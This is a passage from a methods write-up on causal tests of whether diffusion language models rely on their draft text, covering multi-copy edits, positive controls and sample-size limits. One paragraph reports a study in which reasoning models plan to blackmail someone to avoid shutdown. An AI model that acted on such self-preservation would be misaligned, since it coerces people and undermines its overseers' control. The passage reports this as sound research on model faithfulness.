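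*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest published test of changing several copies. The researchers changed numbers in correct solutions to mathematics word problems and checked whether GPT-4 still reached the right answer. It recovered most often when the correct number still appeared earlier in the text, less often when they changed the first appearance of a calculated number, and least often when they changed both that and a later copy. The other copies therefore seem to help the model recover, as they would in the lamp problem.

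Yee and colleagues also separated recoveries in which the model's text mentioned the mistake from those in which it gave the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The extra copies had a smaller effect on the second kind. This distinction doesn't apply to a diffusion model, because its finished text may not show its corrections.

Lanham and colleagues and Yee and colleagues also discarded the text after the last mistake and had the model rewrite it. On a canvas, by contrast, tokens on both sides of the edit may already be visible, and some may repeat what the edit replaced. A late edit to a canvas is therefore more likely to give a null result than an edit in those studies.

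### Corrections and resampling

Most repair tests put an error into a correct draft, but correcting an error in a draft can give a different result. *Breaking the Chain* edited the checklists and other structures that twelve models had filled in before making a decision, either introducing an error or correcting one. Most models followed the edit more often when it introduced an error, so a model's failure to follow a correction is weak evidence that it ignores the structure. The paper plots this difference but gives no average.

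The results also show that a model's answer can match its step-by-step trace even when the model reached the answer another way. When predicting the output of a short program, the largest model gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time, but its answers matched both the original trace and an edited one only 16% of the time. The researchers conclude that capable models worked out the answer directly from the program. The gap mostly disappeared when the models had to pass the trace to a tool that did the final calculation. A diffusion model can similarly work out its answer from the prompt instead of its draft.

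Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with backups that appear in later text. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. For each sentence of the reasoning, they generated 100 new continuations from that point. The models often repeated a removed sentence's idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea did not reappear, and then measured the effect on the decision.

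When a sentence was removed only once, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. When its idea was also absent from the rest of the text, sentences that planned the blackmail had a clearly larger effect than the others. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four rounds of removal and had almost no effect. Selection may bias this comparison, because the model may have already decided against blackmail in the continuations that never return to the plan. Still, the result shows how removing a sentence only once can hide differences in importance.

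Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on how often it happened, whereas sentences with similar meanings that the model generated in that context sometimes prevented it entirely. An injected token might likewise have little effect on a diffusion model because it is out of place. An experimenter who gets a null result with a random token should repeat the test with a wrong token to which the model gave a high probability at that position.

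### Changing every copy together

In the lamp problem, changing both 9s to 7s still leaves "16 - 3 - 4" on the canvas. A consistent edit would read "16 - 5 - 4 = 7, so it sells 7 for". The prompt still says that the shop breaks 3 lamps, so the experimenter needs three arms:

- **Canvas only.** The canvas implies 14 and the prompt implies 18. A product of 14 shows that the model can take the value from the canvas.
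- **Prompt only.** The prompt now says that the shop breaks 5 lamps, but the canvas still has both 9s. A product of 18 again points to the canvas.
- **Both.** Everything implies 14. If the product is still 18, the experimenter has probably missed a copy.

The first two arms make the sources conflict, so they show what the model can use. In the ordinary run the sources agree, and the model may use either or both.

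Four copies can be changed in 15 different combinations. The experimenter can start by changing all four, then restore one at a time to see which is enough to bring back the 18. Changing more tokens also disrupts the text more, so a control arm should change the same number of unrelated tokens.

Editing both copies of the 9 at once also helps to explain the repair rate. If the model restores the first 9 in 90 of 100 runs when only that copy is wrong, but in only 30 of 100 when both are wrong, most of the 90 repairs relied on the second copy. The high repair rate would then be weak evidence that the model could redo the subtraction.

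### Editing before the copies exist

An experimenter can change the first 9 to a 7 before the second 9 appears, when there is only one token to change. If the second copy then comes out as a 7, the model took it from the first. If it is still a 9, the model had another source, such as the prompt. But an earlier edit gives the model more passes in which to repair it, so editing early works best with one of the single-token interventions that keep the original from returning.

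How thorough the edit has to be depends on what the model carries between steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason through a series of hidden states instead of written text. Setting one of six states to zero changed roughly 10% to 20% of the answers, or more, for several models on grade-school mathematics. Early states often influenced much later ones directly. In such a model, if changing the third state leaves the answer the same, the answer may have come directly from the first.

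LLaDA carries only the canvas forward, so if the experimenter changes every copy of a 9 on the canvas at one step, the model can recover the 9 only from the prompt. DiffusionGemma also carries self-conditioning vectors forward, so the experimenter has to change those too.

### A positive control with a free value

A null result means little if the test could not have detected an effect, so the experimenter also needs a positive control, a case where the effect must occur. The lamp problem is a poor choice because its prompt determines every number. A better prompt lets the model choose the number, for example "Pick a number from 10 to 99, write it down, then use it again in a sentence."

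If the number varies from run to run but the two uses agree more often than they would by chance, something must have carried the choice from one position to the other. Suppose the model picks 37 in 30% of runs, 42 in 20%, 73 in 10%, and each of forty other numbers in 1%. Two independent choices would match about 14% of the time (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 40 × 0.01²), so agreement in 98% of runs would be clear evidence that the positions were linked. If the model picked 37 in 95% of runs, independent choices would match at least 90% of the time. For the same reason, the sampler has to draw the number at random, because a sampler that always takes the most probable token could write 37 twice without any link between the positions.

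The experimenter then waits until the first use is visible and the second is still masked, and changes 37 to 62. If the model doesn't fill in the second use as 62 in nearly every run, the edit may not be reaching it properly, perhaps because DiffusionGemma's vector still contains the 37. Until the experimenter fixes this, null results from other prompts don't show whether the model used the draft.

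An experimenter can also test for overdetermination by having the model write the number three times, then masking the third copy and leaving the other two visible. Suppose the third copy follows the edit in 40 of 100 runs when the experimenter changes one visible copy, and in 97 when they change both. A test that changed only one copy would then miss more than half of the cases in which the third copy relied on the other two.

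Copying a number is easier than calculating with it, so this control shows only that the test can detect strong dependence. Asking the model to pick a number and then write its double would be closer to the lamp problem.

### The smallest effect the test could have found

The experimenter should report how large an effect the sample could have missed. If the paired runs share their random draws and none of n independent pairs differ, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate of differences is about 3/n. That limit is about 3% for 100 pairs and 1% for 300.

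The number of pairs can also be chosen in advance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference when the true rate is r, the experimenter needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

This gives 59 pairs for a rate of 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%.

If the runs don't share their random draws, an effect has to be detected as an increase above the noise floor, which takes a much larger sample. With a noise floor of 22%, about 1,160 runs per arm are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 27% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 32% takes about 305 runs per arm.

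These limits apply to the average over the tokens tested. If an experimenter picks 100 tokens at random and finds no effect, up to about 3% of the tokens in such drafts could still matter, and these could include the few numbers the answer depends on. To find out whether those numbers matter, the experimenter would need to test them separately, with enough runs for each.
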